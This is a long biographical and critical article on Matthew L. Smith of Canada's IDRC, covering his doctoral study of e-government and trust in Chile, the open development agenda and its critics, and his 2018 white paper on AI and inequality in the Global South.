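# Matthew L. Smith of IDRC: from open development to AI for development

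## Education, doctoral research and posts at IDRC

Matthew L. Smith is a specialist in technology and development at the International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a Canadian Crown corporation (a state-owned body) that funds research in and for developing countries. Since joining in 2008, he has helped to define the idea of "open development", co-written IDRC's 2018 white paper on artificial intelligence and managed its AI programme in Africa. This work gave him a say in which research on AI in poorer countries received public money, and that funding has grown. IDRC says its Artificial Intelligence for Development programme (AI4D), which it funds jointly with the British foreign ministry, is worth more than 100 million Canadian dollars and has networks in more than 35 countries.

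He also publishes as Matthew Longshore Smith. He is not Marshall S. Smith, who wrote a chapter in *Open Development*, the 2014 book that Matthew Smith co-edited.

### IDRC and ICT4D

IDRC opened in 1970 on the view that a poor country which relies on outside experts stays dependent on them. It therefore pays researchers in those countries to produce the evidence their own governments need. From the 1990s, a growing part of that money went to information and communication technologies for development (ICT4D), the study and use of phones, computers and networks to improve lives in poorer countries. *Connecting ICTs to Development* (Elder, Emdon and colleagues, 2013) describes ICT4D as a heresy that became orthodoxy in little more than a decade. IDRC's yearly budget for it rose from $7 million to $33 million between 2001 and 2006, and outside partners such as Microsoft and the British aid ministry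 also contributed. Smith arrived after that boom. By the Arab Spring of 2011, ICT4D was no longer central to debates on development policy, though many governments in emerging economies had their own budgets for such projects.

Program officers at a research funder influence a field by choosing which themes to fund, commissioning studies, agreeing with each grantee on what a study will cover, and editing the results into books that introduce newcomers to the field. They seldom do the fieldwork themselves. At IDRC their influence could be large, because the ICT4D staff preferred to back "partners, not projects" and funded the same groups through several rounds of grants. When IDRC began funding networks of telecommunications policy researchers around 2002, it found very few people in developing countries working on the subject, but a decade later the networks had trained hundreds.

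That account comes from IDRC's own staff, who had reason to be favourable. But they also report outside reviewers' complaints that the networks published little in peer-reviewed journals and that most of their influence on policy came from a few groups working on telecommunications. Some pilot projects left communities with equipment that nobody could afford to run, and pilots in general provided poor evidence of whether anyone's health, schooling or income had improved.

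### Three degrees and a study of trust

Smith holds an MSc in artificial intelligence from the University of Edinburgh, and an MSc in development studies and a PhD in information systems from the London School of Economics (LSE). His PhD thesis is dated September 2007. His published biographies give no years for the two master's degrees. The Org's *Matthew Smith*, an entry in an online staff directory, lists a first degree in cognitive science from the University of California, San Diego, which the other biographies leave out.

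Smith's doctorate grew out of paid research he did in 2004 for the Inter-American Development Bank. *The Role of Information and Communication Technology in Building Trust in Governance* (Avgerou, Ciborra and colleagues, 2005), which he co-authored, compared four online government services in Chile and Brazil to assess whether they made public institutions more worthy of trust. For his thesis, Smith kept the two Chilean services and also examined whether citizens noticed any such improvement.

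Surveys had recorded falling trust in democratic governments for some thirty years, and enthusiasts hoped that putting government services online would reverse the trend. By one estimate, only fifteen per cent of such projects in developing countries succeeded. Most research on the link to trust used large opinion surveys, which could show whether users of government websites trusted government more or less than other people did, but not why. In *Confianza a la Chilena*, Smith (2007) asked instead "how, for whom, and in what circumstances" an online service changes trust.

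One of the two services was the tax authority's website, which offered taxpayers a completed income tax return that many simply accepted. The other was ChileCompra, a procurement site on which public bodies published what they wanted to buy and firms bid to supply it. Smith chose them partly because both had won awards. If a service that had plainly made government faster and more open failed to build trust, that would cast doubt on the theory that efficiency and openness build trust. He pooled 84 interviews and focus groups with 113 people, plus seven surveys, from the bank study, a World Bank study and his own fieldwork.

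The method rests on critical realism, a philosophy of science that the British philosopher Roy Bhaskar developed in the 1970s. It holds that the world exists independently of what anyone believes about it, that theories about the world are fallible, and that explaining an event means finding the mechanism that produced it. A mechanism is a tendency that may operate in one setting and not in another, and several can counteract each other at once. Smith (2008), in *Testable theory development for small-N studies*, a conference paper on research with few cases, sets out the form an explanation should therefore take: x causes y in circumstances c, with all three specified. Suppose the theory is that openness builds trust, and a government site that publishes outdated, poor-quality data earns none. This doesn't refute the theory, because the site never provided the openness. The researcher therefore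 has to establish what each service actually did before asking how people responded.

For that reason, the thesis separates *trustworthiness* (whether an institution deserves trust) from *trust* (whether people give it). The two are linked by "cues", the signs a citizen uses to judge an agency. A cue can relate to the agency's competence or its motives, and motives are divided into interests and values. Smith drew on existing theories to derive fifteen hypotheses about how an online service might affect trust.

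| Type | What should affect trust | What he found |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | A faster, more accurate or cheaper service | Both services improved; users noticed only what touched their own time or money |
| Competence | Better service at the physical office | Tax only; a few people welcomed shorter queues |
| Competence | Published performance figures that meet expectations | Users of both services ignored them |
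| Competence | Performance figures tied to real accountability | Neither service had this |
| Interests | Direct benefits to the user | The strongest cue in both cases |
| Interests | A site that is easy and useful | Users treated this as one more personal benefit |
| Interests | Channels for complaints and comments | No visible effect |
| Interests | Openness backed by accountability | Users wanted the information for their own purposes |
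| Interests | Less corruption | No effect for tax; for ChileCompra it depended on who won contracts |
| Interests | More state power over citizens (should destroy trust) | Tax only; inconclusive |
| Interests | More state power that yields better services | Tax only; inconclusive |
| Values | A change in the institution's ethos | No prediction, no test |
| Values | More people obeying the rules | Tax only; few noticed |
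| Values | Less room for arbitrary decisions | A minor factor; some taxpayers with bad memories of officials were glad of it |
| Values | Fairer distribution of benefits | ChileCompra only; small firms that won contracts noticed |

Only the hypothesis about direct benefits turned out as predicted. Smith summed up the citizen's rule of thumb as "What have you done for me lately?" People outside government could not see the large gains inside it, such as automatic checks on tax returns. Suppliers judged ChileCompra's efficiency by how long the state took to pay them, and since payment took as long as before, many concluded that little had changed.

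ChileCompra was designed to make public purchasing visible, and it did, yet the users surveyed rated the tax site as more transparent. Suppliers focused less on the mass of published data than on how officials picked the winning bid, which they could not see. Firms that lost bids talked mainly about corruption, while firms that won contracts seldom dwelt on it. Because the same website supplied evidence for opposite beliefs, Smith concluded that a government can come to deserve more trust without receiving it. In his view, technology cannot resolve this, because in a democracy some people will always lose by a public decision.

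The study has several limitations. Smith could compare eight of the fifteen hypotheses across both services, but he tested five in only one service and did not test the other two. Most of the users he interviewed had lower incomes, which may have made them more alert to costs and benefits than other users. Chile's institutions already worked fairly well, and Smith acknowledged that his findings might not hold at all where people distrust the state. Both services also concern money, which may make self-interest more prominent than it would be in a health or school service.

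He describes a more serious weakness himself. The thesis reads as if he developed the theory first and then tested it, but in the afterword he explains that the fifteen hypotheses took clear shape only when he wrote them up, and that he formed the narrower versions for each service after collecting the data. This matters because the 2008 paper criticises researchers who justify their results after the fact. He also concedes that he spread his effort over many possible causes and spent much time on some that proved unimportant. The findings are better read as well-grounded explanations of two cases than as predictions that passed a test.

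Chrisanti Avgerou, one of Smith's co-authors on the bank study, later extended it without him and drew a different lesson. In a 2007 study of Brazil's electronic voting system, Avgerou and other colleagues concluded that online government needs trust to succeed and cannot make up for its absence. Smith objected that a single case involving institutions people already trusted could not show this, and that they had gathered no evidence from citizens. The objection is fair, but his own two cases also came from trusted institutions, so they do not settle the question either.

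The thesis briefly discusses AI near its end. Smith had already argued that when software takes over from clerks, discretion passes to the people who design it, so governments should open their algorithms to inspection. He noted that AI would make inspection harder, because the learned weights of a neural network mean little to non-experts, and that the public can hold people to account but not software. He raised, but did not answer, the question of whether people would trust an unwelcome decision more or less because a computer had made it.

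In *Limitations to Building Institutional Trustworthiness through E-Government*, Smith (2011) returns to the same two services to ask why good technology may fail to make an institution more deserving of trust. He accepts that such systems can improve efficiency and openness, but finds limits where officials keep discretion, where rules stay ambiguous, or where the system widens the gap in power between state and citizen. In Chile, for example, ChileCompra left officials to choose the winning bid, and the tax authority gained a much fuller picture of each taxpayer. Smith calls the task a "constrained optimisation problem", meaning a search for the best available balance when no design can satisfy every value at once. A service tailored to each user, for example, may be more efficient but treat citizens less equally.

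### Posts since 2008

Smith joined IDRC in 2008, according to a 2014 biography published by Cyber Dialogue, a Canadian forum on internet policy. His May 2008 conference paper still has an LSE address, so he probably joined in the second half of that year. His published biographies do not name his first team. He may have started as a program officer in Connectivity and Equity in the Americas, IDRC's technology programme for that region, which would fit his recent work in Chile.

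By 2013 he was a senior program officer, overseeing research on how information networks could promote "open, inclusive and rights-based information societies in the South". IDRC used the same words for the aims of its Information and Networks programme, which Laurent Elder led. Smith co-wrote two chapters of the book that Elder and colleagues edited that year. One covers online government, the subject of his thesis, and the other covers how to evaluate ICT4D research. IDRC favoured a modest approach to such evaluation, looking for changes in what particular people and organisations do, because a small grant will not visibly affect a country's economy.

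In the mid-2010s IDRC started a five-year programme called Networked Economies. Asia Research News reported that the programme would test digital innovations and try to spread them in education, business and democracy. Smith worked with the programme's staff, and his best-documented work from these years concerns schooling. IDRC had given a grant to FIT-ED, a Philippine foundation for technology in education, to plan a research network on digital learning in Asia and Africa. According to FIT-ED's *Scoping Technological Innovations in Education in Asia* (2016), the foundation and Smith, who was IDRC's contact for the project, agreed in May 2015 to limit the work to Asia.

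FIT-ED reviewed the literature and chose four kinds of digital learning: open online courses, tutoring software, educational games and analysis of data on how students learn. It then called for proposals and received 28, of which an expert panel recommended eight. In November, IDRC agreed to fund the network. Before the literature review began, an understanding between a funder and a grantee had already left Africa out of the plan.

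The first question on the network's agenda was how, to what extent and "under what conditions" digital learning meets its goals. This resembles the question in Smith's thesis but does not prove his influence, because FIT-ED wrote the agenda and Smith had adapted the formula from earlier writers on evaluation.

By April 2018 he was a senior program specialist. His entry on the ICTD 2015 conference site, updated some years after the event, places him in IDRC's Education and Science division, working on AI4D Africa "among others". The OECD's profile page, *Matthew Smith*, gives the same title and division and says that he manages AI4D Africa. Neither page is dated, but both must be from 2020 or later, since AI4D dates the launch of the African programme to that year.

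The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that issues widely used principles on AI, also lists him in its expert group on AI risk and accountability. The group compares the frameworks that governments and companies use to manage AI risks and looks for ways to make them compatible. According to its web page, *AI Risk & Accountability*, it also promotes accountability for harm. The group belongs to a larger network of experts that first met in early 2020 and that the OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024) describes as informal. Members give advice but do not make rules. The OECD lists Smith under "Academia", although his employer is a public funder, and does not give the year he joined.

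Senior program specialist is the latest post on record for him. No dated public source confirms that he still held it in late 2026.

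## Open development: the hypothesis, the 2014 book and its critics

Open development uses openness, made possible by digital networks, to reach development goals such as better schooling or more accountable government. Wikipedia, open-source software (programs whose code anyone may read and change) and downloadable government data are familiar examples of openness. Smith and his IDRC colleagues proposed that such practices could make development more inclusive, and IDRC funded research on the idea for about a decade.

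### From a farm meeting to a hypothesis

In 2008, the year Smith joined IDRC, a group met on a farm near London, Ontario, to discuss the future of ICT4D. They drew a map of the issues and noticed that some form of openness ran through much of the research IDRC supported. Smith, Elder and Emdon recall this "ah ha" moment in *Open Development*, a 2011 journal editorial, but do not list who was there.

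In *Quality of Openness*, an evaluation written for IDRC, Reilly and McMahon (2015) trace open development to IDRC's earlier work on software licences and copyright. From 2003 to 2005 IDRC funded a network that studied open-source licensing, and learned that a licence alone seldom produced the innovation that theory predicted. It then funded research on access to knowledge, including how copyright affects the supply of learning materials in Africa. The farm meeting therefore gave a common name to work IDRC was already funding, and that name would fit the work whether or not openness explained its results.

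Smith and Laurent Elder soon tried to define the term. The article they published, Smith and Elder (2010), *Open ICT Ecosystems Transforming the Developing World*, lists Smith as a programme officer in Connectivity and Equity in the Americas, which confirms where he worked by then. It describes a social arrangement as open if it favours:

- universal over restricted access;
- universal over restricted participation in groups and institutions;
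- collaborative over centralised production.

Openness in this sense is a matter of degree. The article ranks a dozen or so activities from less to more open, including these:

| Activity | Less open | In between | More open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government information | Paper records for people who can visit the office | Data online | Data that people can reuse or help to compile |
| Government decisions | Officials decide centrally | Officials publish information and invite comments | Citizens help decide, for example on budgets |
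| Science | Journals that charge readers | Free online journals | Open research data |
| Teaching materials | Textbooks | Free content online | Content that teachers may also adapt |

Smith and Elder expected benefits for several reasons. Free content can reach far more people, who can interpret it in light of their own circumstances. Software and devices that users may modify let poor people adapt technology to their needs. Sharing also leads to more sharing, because plentiful free content holds down the price of competing content and encourages others to copy the model. When the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) put its course materials online, for instance, many other universities did the same.

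Some of the article's examples show the value of connectivity more than the value of openness. M-PESA lets Kenyans without bank accounts bank by phone, but a phone company runs it and customers cannot alter it, so it is open only in the sense that it widens access. Smith and Elder also warn that open systems can spread hatred, fraud and surveillance, so governments have to look for the right level of openness. They call the benefits an assumption that "needs to be tested".

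In the 2011 editorial, "open" describes networked activities in which relatively more information is free to use or modify and more people can take part. The editorial's hypothesis is that these activities "can lead to development outcomes that are both inclusive and transformative". Outcomes are inclusive when poor people act as producers and innovators rather than only receiving what others provide, and transformative when they change who holds power.

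Smith and colleagues wanted openness that serves development, "not openness for openness' sake". They admitted that the word was perhaps better for marketing than for analysis, since some use it to defend free markets and others state support for public goods. They declined to favour open policies in advance, and asked readers to question arguments for both open and closed systems.

The hypothesis that openness "can" help works better as a research agenda than as a theory, however, because no number of failures would disprove it. In his 2008 conference paper, Smith had said that an explanation must specify the circumstances in which a cause has its effect, and the hypothesis does not specify them. Other researchers would have to identify them by answering the editorial's research question, which echoes the "for whom" of his thesis.

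### The land records of Bangalore

The editorial itself includes a case in which openness harmed the poor. In 2007 Benjamin, Bhuvaneswari and Manjunatha studied Bhoomi, a programme that computerised land records, and its effects in Bangalore, in southern India. According to Smith and colleagues, they found that people who were already rich and powerful used the newly available records to capture land on a large scale.

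As a simplified example, suppose a smallholder and a property developer can both consult the same land register. The smallholder already knows which plot she farms, so she gains little beyond an easier way to get a copy of her title. The developer can search hundreds of plots, find owners whose papers are incomplete, and hire lawyers and brokers to act on what he finds. The value of access depends on money, legal help and contacts that the register does not provide. If the developer exploits a flaw in the smallholder's title to take her plot, she ends up worse off than when the records were on paper in a distant office.

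A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the Bangalore case was never open enough. Digitising a register widens access, but it gives landholders no part in compiling the records or deciding how others may use them. But if an arrangement counts as open only when poor people have as much influence over it as rich people, then openness requires the equality it was supposed to help bring about.

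The editorial describes the case in a single sentence, with no figure for the land that changed hands and no comparison with places that kept paper records. It also equates digitisation with open data, although a computerised register is not necessarily free for everyone to consult. The case is enough to show that access does not automatically bring benefits, but not how often the poor lose out.

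### The MIT Press book

IDRC's call for papers on openness drew more than 80 proposals, and in 2010 Smith and Elder hosted a workshop in Ottawa. Some of the papers appeared in the journal issue that the editorial introduced. Smith then edited *Open development* with Katherine Reilly, a communication scholar at Simon Fraser University who had attended the workshop. IDRC's library record dates the book to 2013, while Penguin Random House lists the e-book under 10 January 2014.

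In *Open Development*, editors Smith and Reilly begin from the claim that digital networks have made new forms of cooperation possible. They describe open models as some combination of sharing ideas, reusing and revising content, making processes more transparent, widening participation and producing things together. They present open development both as a subject for research and as a view of how development agencies should work.

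Yochai Benkler, a legal scholar known for his work on how volunteers produce things like Wikipedia, wrote the foreword. He sees open models as a way around governments and markets that fail. Where a telephone company is too powerful or officials are corrupt, people can build an alternative, as Indonesians did with community Wi-Fi networks that offered affordable broadband. Kenyans built software to track violence, and others later used it to monitor elections and natural disasters.

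The book has three parts, which The Communication Initiative describes in its summary, *Open Development*. "Models of Openness" describes applications such as open-source biotechnology, "Openness in Tension" deals with conflicts with existing institutions, and "Constructing Openness" covers how people's knowledge and intentions affect the results.

Several chapters in the middle part identify obstacles that free access does not remove. Leslie Chan and Eve Gray examine academic publishing, where universities reward staff for appearing in highly cited journals and editors choose articles they expect others to cite. Making articles free to read does not change those incentives, so research that matters mainly to the Global South can remain marginal. Aaron Martin and Carla Bonina show that opening sensitive government data can violate citizens' privacy. Jeremy de Beer and Chidi Oguamanam, writing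 about Nigeria, point to trade agreements that press countries to adopt stricter intellectual property rules.

Smith later conceded that the 2014 book dealt more with potential than with "realities on the ground". He and Ruhiya Kristine Seward, an IDRC program officer, wrote this in the preface to the collection *Making Open Development Inclusive* (Smith and Seward, 2020).

### Equity, public control and intent

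The most searching criticism came in January 2009, before the hypothesis had its final form. In *Comments on IDRC's draft paper on 'open ICT4D'*, the Indian non-profit IT for Change called the draft path-breaking but argued that openness is a property of a technology or an institution and leaves out differences between the people who use it. It therefore proposed the slogan "openness with equity". Equity may require unequal treatment, such as public money for groups that could not otherwise take part.

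Its example was ICANN, the body that manages the internet's system of names and addresses. Anyone could join ICANN's public email lists, but IT for Change estimated that people in developing countries wrote fewer than five per cent of the messages. ICANN still cited its openness as grounds for making political decisions that affected the whole world. An institution can thus use its openness to claim the consent of people who don't take part. The estimate rests on a cursory look at a month of messages, but the argument holds as long as the imbalance is large.

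In a 2011 editorial, Smith and colleagues accepted much of this. They wrote that people with resources might benefit most from openness, and called for attention to who holds power. The word "inclusive" is central to their 2011 hypothesis but does not appear in the 2010 version. IT for Change may have prompted the addition, though Smith and colleagues do not credit it in the editorial.

Parminder Jeet Singh and Anita Gurumurthy of IT for Change took the criticism further in a chapter of the MIT Press book, arguing that "publicness" is a better foundation for development than openness. A social media site can be free and open to everyone while a company controls what people see and changes the rules when it likes, whereas a public institution should answer to the people it affects. Their position conflicts with Benkler's because they want stronger public institutions, and a way around a failing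 government does not repair it.

Later events favoured Singh and Gurumurthy's side of the argument. By 2020 Smith and Seward were describing how a few companies controlled much of what people read online, and how Facebook had become the main public forum in many countries. They also quoted Jo Bates, a critic of Britain's open data policy, who feared that such data could become "little more than a corporate subsidy" while governments cut public services. Their book treats governance, meaning who sets the rules for producing and sharing knowledge, as the central problem. That concedes much to Singh and Gurumurthy, although Smith and Seward kept the word "open".

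Ineke Buskens, who wrote about gender for both the 2011 journal issue and the book, focused on intent. An organisation can present a project as open while keeping control of it, so she asked researchers and practitioners to be honest about their own motives. The editorial endorsed the point. But intent is hard for outsiders to verify, and a sincere organisation can still run a project that mostly serves the well-off. Her argument is therefore more useful for exposing false claims of openness than for predicting results.

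### What IDRC's projects had found by 2015

The hypothesis soon affected what IDRC funded. In its strategy for 2010 to 2015, IDRC asked whether open knowledge societies lead to fairer and more sustainable development. In 2011 it merged three regional technology programmes into one called Information and Networks, which had openness as one of its four main aims. Halfway through the programme, Reilly and Rob McMahon, of the University of New Brunswick, evaluated its work on openness using an assigned sample of 11 of its 14 openness projects. They interviewed the lead researchers, read project documents and ran surveys or focus groups for some projects. Reilly had co-edited the MIT Press book, so she was assessing a field she had helped to create.

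Reilly and McMahon found that most early projects had surveyed existing practice, agreed on definitions and produced training materials, and that only the newer ones set out to measure effects. They considered this order sensible, but it meant that nearly seven years after the farm meeting, IDRC knew much more about how to run open projects than about whether they improved people's lives.

The individual results were mixed. One project found that people in the Global North did most of the editing of Wikipedia's articles on the Middle East. Another found that farmers and schoolchildren in Cambodia, and nurses in Mongolia and the Philippines, learned as well at a distance as others did face to face. That is good evidence for distance teaching but weak evidence for openness, since a course that charges fees and forbids copying can also teach at a distance. Researchers on a project about African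 innovation concluded that trade secrets and other informal protections suited small informal businesses better than patents. Although the programme was devoted to openness, this finding supports some secrecy, which fits the editorial's promise to favour whatever works.

### The 2017 redefinition

Researchers also had trouble applying the definitions. Specialists in open data or open teaching materials usually require a particular licence or file format, but governments and teachers in the Global South often shared data and materials freely without meeting those requirements. Strict definitions excluded these cases and encouraged projects to count a dataset as a success once it was online, even if nobody used it.

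Smith and Seward (2017), in *Openness as social praxis*, therefore defined openness by what people do. They identified three processes:

- *Open production* lets anyone contribute. In peer production, as on Wikipedia, the contributors largely govern themselves; in crowdsourcing, an organisation sets the tasks.
- *Open distribution* makes content available to anyone at no charge.
- *Open consumption* covers what people then do with it, such as keeping, reusing, revising, combining or passing it on.

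Each process must be free of charge and must not discriminate over who takes part. Smith had replaced a scale of openness with two conditions that an activity either meets or fails. The term "consumption" usefully directs attention to users. In Bangalore, a researcher would have to ask who was consulting the land records and what they did with them.

However, the new definition does not answer IT for Change's criticism. A non-discriminatory rule allows anyone to take part, but people without a phone, spare time or the right language still cannot, so the rule alone does not ensure equity.

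In their co-edited 2020 book, Smith and Seward defined open development as the strategic use of these processes "in the pursuit of advancing human development". This makes development the aim rather than a guaranteed result, so a project can count as open development and still fail. They also dropped the requirement that it be digital. Smith also co-edited *Critical Perspectives on Open Development* (Chib, Bentley and Smith, 2021), which kept a different working definition, limited to "networked" sharing that contributes to positive social change. A poster in a clinic that tells patients which services the government owes them could qualify under the 2020 definition but not the 2021 one.

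### Who benefited

*Making Open Development Inclusive* brings together ten years of research, and its introduction reviews studies of who uses open resources. Rebecca Rumbul's 2015 study of projects that used government data to engage citizens in Kenya and South Africa found that users were mostly educated and about 70 per cent male. Tiago Peixoto and Jonathan Fox examined 23 projects that collected citizens' views or complaints online. Governments responded to a high degree in only seven of them, and the people most in need were usually underrepresented. A study of 68 free online courses from Harvard and MIT found that American users tended to live in richer and better-educated neighbourhoods than the average US resident.

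Other results were more encouraging. In Colombia, the Philippines and South Africa, 80 per cent of those who took such courses came from low- and middle-income groups, and women were more likely than men to finish. Developing countries accounted for over 70 per cent of the online use of 137 free academic books. But most people in those three countries have low or middle incomes, and more than four-fifths of the world's population lives in developing countries, so these shares do not show that poorer people are overrepresented or that users benefit.

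Smith and Seward give three reasons for the unequal results. Projects concentrated on supplying content and neglected the help people needed to use it. Many of the models came from North America and Europe and relied on assumptions that did not suit other places. Governments were slow to adopt supportive policies, or adopted them but failed to carry them out.

A project in Lebanon shows what attention to use can involve. Scientists at the American University of Beirut taught villagers to test their own water with cheap kits. Village committees discussed the results publicly and took them to local authorities, and one village gained a permanent testing laboratory. Besides data, the villagers had the training, equipment and route to officials that the smallholder in the land-records example lacked. This is one favourable case, from a project that IDRC supported.

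*Critical Perspectives on Open Development* came out of a research programme funded with British and Canadian public money. Six teams wrote theories about matters such as trust and learning, and in 2016 the programme chose six other teams to test them in Asia and Africa. The editors open with the failure of Bribespot, an app from Transparency International's Cambodian branch that let people report bribes anonymously and showed them on a map. By 2016, after about two years, it had collected only sixty reports. Chib and colleagues point out that an app cannot make people willing to report officials or guarantee their safety if they do. A worthy purpose and openness to any citizen with a phone or computer were not enough for Bribespot to succeed.

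In a chapter of the same book, Singh and Gurumurthy, now writing with Nandini Chami, proposed a democratic alternative to "neoliberal openness". Smith had helped to publish the strongest critics of his own idea. But IDRC employed or funded the people who produced the 2015 evaluation and both later volumes, and it had less reason to publicise failures than successes. The unfavourable findings therefore deserve more weight than the favourable ones.

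## The AI divide and the 2018 white paper

In April 2018 IDRC published *Artificial intelligence and human development*, a white paper by Smith and Sujaya Neupane, a neuroscientist then at MIT. One of Smith's master's degrees is in artificial intelligence. Smith and Neupane (2018) asked who in poorer countries would gain from AI and who would lose, and proposed research to find out.

IDRC's library record classes the paper as a synthesis report, meaning a review of existing work. Britain's aid ministry, the Department for International Development (DFID), partly funded it. Smith's tweet announcing the paper, saved on the Harvard bookmarking service TagTeam, tagged DFID's evidence account and a programme called INASSA, so the money may have come through that programme.

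Smith and Neupane name no intended reader. They mostly recommend research, and want researchers in the Global South to lead it, so they were probably addressing research funders and governments. According to IDRC's web summary, the paper was meant to improve understanding of how to use AI ethically and equitably in development. Smith also discussed AI's opportunities and challenges in an interview with Charting Change, a series that IDRC produced with Canadian Geographic. The magazine introduced him as the paper's lead author. Because IDRC helped produce the series, the interview is closer to publicity than to independent scrutiny.

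### Cheaper activities, good and bad

Smith and Neupane argue that AI will have wide effects because it uses existing infrastructure, such as the internet and large datasets, to cut the cost of an activity. A developer pays once to train a system on many examples. Each use after that costs little, and people can often reach the system on phones they already own.

For example, researchers at Makerere University in Uganda trained software to recognise disease in phone photographs of cassava, a staple crop in Africa, and map its spread. Surveyors may have to travel for months to do the same work. The same group built software that checks blood samples for malaria where trained microscopists are scarce. It outperformed antibody tests. In India, evaluators found that the tutoring platform Mindspark was a cost-effective way to match lessons to each pupil's level. But Smith and Neupane acknowledged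 that the Global South still had few AI applications to learn from.

Harmful activities become cheaper in the same way. A police force that cannot afford officers to watch every camera can use software to search the footage for a face, and a propagandist can tailor messages to thousands of small groups. The outcome depends on who has the means and the motive to use AI.

In their encyclopedia entry *Artificial Intelligence and Development*, Smith and Seward (2022) repeated the claim that AI's predictions can spread at minimal cost, but added the condition "provided the data exist". They also wrote that a trained model can usually run on a handheld device, often without an internet connection. That is true of a crop-disease detector but not of the most capable AI systems of 2026, which run in data centres. A few companies in a few countries control those systems and the chips and data centres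 they need, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). Using AI may still be cheap, but the user now often depends on a foreign supplier.

### A gap in who designs AI

The older term "digital divide" refers to unequal access to devices and networks. Smith and Neupane define the "AI divide" as the gap between those who can design and deploy AI applications and those who cannot. This gap determines who has a say in what developers build. They also mention a "data divide", the shortage of AI training datasets from the Global South.

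Suppose a farmer in Malawi has a smartphone and a good signal, so the digital divide no longer excludes her. If the only crop-disease app covers American maize and works in English, she still cannot get her own crops or language added. Smith and Neupane's own example was the driverless car, which engineers mostly designed and tested on the well-marked roads of the Global North.

The AI divide also exists within countries, along lines of gender, ethnicity and class. As evidence of the divide between regions, Smith and Neupane cite a forecast by the consultancy PwC that China and North America would receive 70 per cent of AI's global economic impact. Because China is included, the divide is not simply one between North and South.

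*Excitement, concern, and hope for AI in the Global South*, an undated essay Smith wrote after the white paper, uses the term "AI divide" more broadly. It describes one level of the divide in infrastructure and data, with about four billion people still offline, and another in the design, development and use of AI. This broader meaning includes the digital and data divides. It is also harder to measure, because a country can gain many AI users without gaining any designers.

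Microsoft's estimates of AI use illustrate the difficulty. They give the share of working-age people who used a generative AI product, meaning one that produces text, images or other content:

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 |

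In its report on late 2025, Microsoft (2026) stressed that adoption had grown nearly twice as fast in the North. That is true in percentage points, but adoption in each region grew by about 8 per cent relative to its starting level. In Microsoft's (2026) figures for the following quarter, adoption grew faster in the North on both measures. Microsoft infers these shares from data from its own products and then adjusts for other devices, so the estimates may be less reliable where most people go online by phone.

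These figures measure use, so they provide little evidence about who designs AI. Language provides better evidence that the AI divide is more than a lack of access. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found lower adoption in countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages have little digital text, even after adjusting for income and internet access. The company's blog post *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* partly attributes faster adoption in Asia to AI's improving command of Asian languages. Such improvements can make AI more useful to people without giving them any say in how companies build it.

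The white paper's definition also treats designing and deploying AI as one ability. The World Bank separates adopting existing tools, adapting them to local needs and building the most advanced models. A university can adapt a model to a local language without the billions needed to create one, so the gap in adaptation should be easier to close than the gap in building models.

### The case for expecting inequality and unrest

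Smith and Neupane's warning about the future rests on three premises:

- **Breadth and speed:** AI works in the background of many other technologies, so people will feel its harms more widely and sooner than those of earlier inventions.
- **Conditions in the Global South:** Weak regulation, scarce skills, high unemployment and low tax revenue make the harms likelier and leave governments less able to respond.
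- **Precedent:** Earlier digital technologies brought unequal benefits.

The 2018 white paper concludes that if the world continues "blindly forward", it should expect more inequality, economic disruption and social unrest, and political instability in some countries.

AI has spread fast. According to the World Bank, the steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20, while middle-income countries produced half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. The comparison somewhat overstates AI's speed, because middle-income countries such as India and Brazil are not the poorest ones and together hold most of the world's population. Fast adoption does not show that harms arrive equally fast, but it does leave governments less time to prepare for any that do.

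Most of the harms that Smith and Neupane describe happened in the Global North. For example, an American program for predicting reoffending wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. They cite a few Southern cases, including Facebook's role in spreading hatred of the Rohingya minority in Myanmar. But they do not compare similar AI systems in richer and poorer countries, so their premise about conditions in the Global South relies mainly on general reasoning about weak institutions.

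Smith and Neupane offer more figures on jobs, but the forecasts disagree widely. An Oxford study estimated that machines could take over 47 per cent of jobs within 10 to 20 years. An OECD study put the share at 9 per cent, because many jobs include tasks that machines cannot do. Another forecast put 85 per cent of jobs in Ethiopia at risk. They concede that their pessimism about jobs rests on projections "without much supporting evidence", and recall that people once expected cash machines to eliminate bank tellers. In his later essay, Smith repeated without that caution a World Bank estimate that automation could affect two-thirds of jobs in developing countries.

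A newer estimate reverses the ranking of rich and poor countries. The World Bank press release *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) puts the share of jobs at risk of automation by generative AI at 4.5 per cent in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2 per cent in high-income ones. Generative AI mainly affects clerical and professional work, which is less common in poor countries, and low wages give employers less reason to replace workers with machines. The estimate does not refute the forecast for Ethiopia, which covered automation more generally, but it weakens the case for expecting AI to destroy proportionally more jobs in the Global South.

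Poorer countries could still get a worse balance of losses and gains from AI. A 2026 study of 135 countries by the World Bank and the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, found that disruption in developing economies may arrive before gains in productivity, according to Digital Watch's *ILO and World Bank paper says GenAI may deepen labour-market divides*. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that this is because workers whose jobs AI could automate are often online already, while those whose work it could improve often lack reliable internet access. For example, a bookkeeper in a capital city might lose work to AI before a rural nurse can use it to help with a diagnosis.

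This finding also resolves an apparent contradiction in the white paper. Smith and Neupane claim both that AI spreads through existing infrastructure and that much of the Global South lacks the infrastructure it needs. Both can be true if some harms require only a connected office or a social media account, while many benefits also require local data, trained staff and working public services. In *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, the World Bank reported that weak electricity, connectivity, data, skills and institutions still limit what countries gain from AI.

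The evidence on open development supports the claim that digital technologies often help better-off people most. But Smith and Neupane concede that the past is "often a poor predictor", and if AI differs from earlier technologies in speed and reach, as they argue, those technologies are a weaker guide to its effects. AI might also help people whom earlier tools did not, such as those who cannot read but can talk to a phone. Unequal benefits can still leave everyone better off, so precedent alone is not enough to predict social unrest.

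Smith and Neupane's warning about instability depends on several further steps: AI removes jobs, income tax revenue falls just as more people need state support, and unemployed young people become a source of unrest, as in the Arab Spring. Any of these steps might not happen, and Smith and Neupane do not estimate how likely instability is. The evidence therefore supports their warning about inequality better than their warning about instability.

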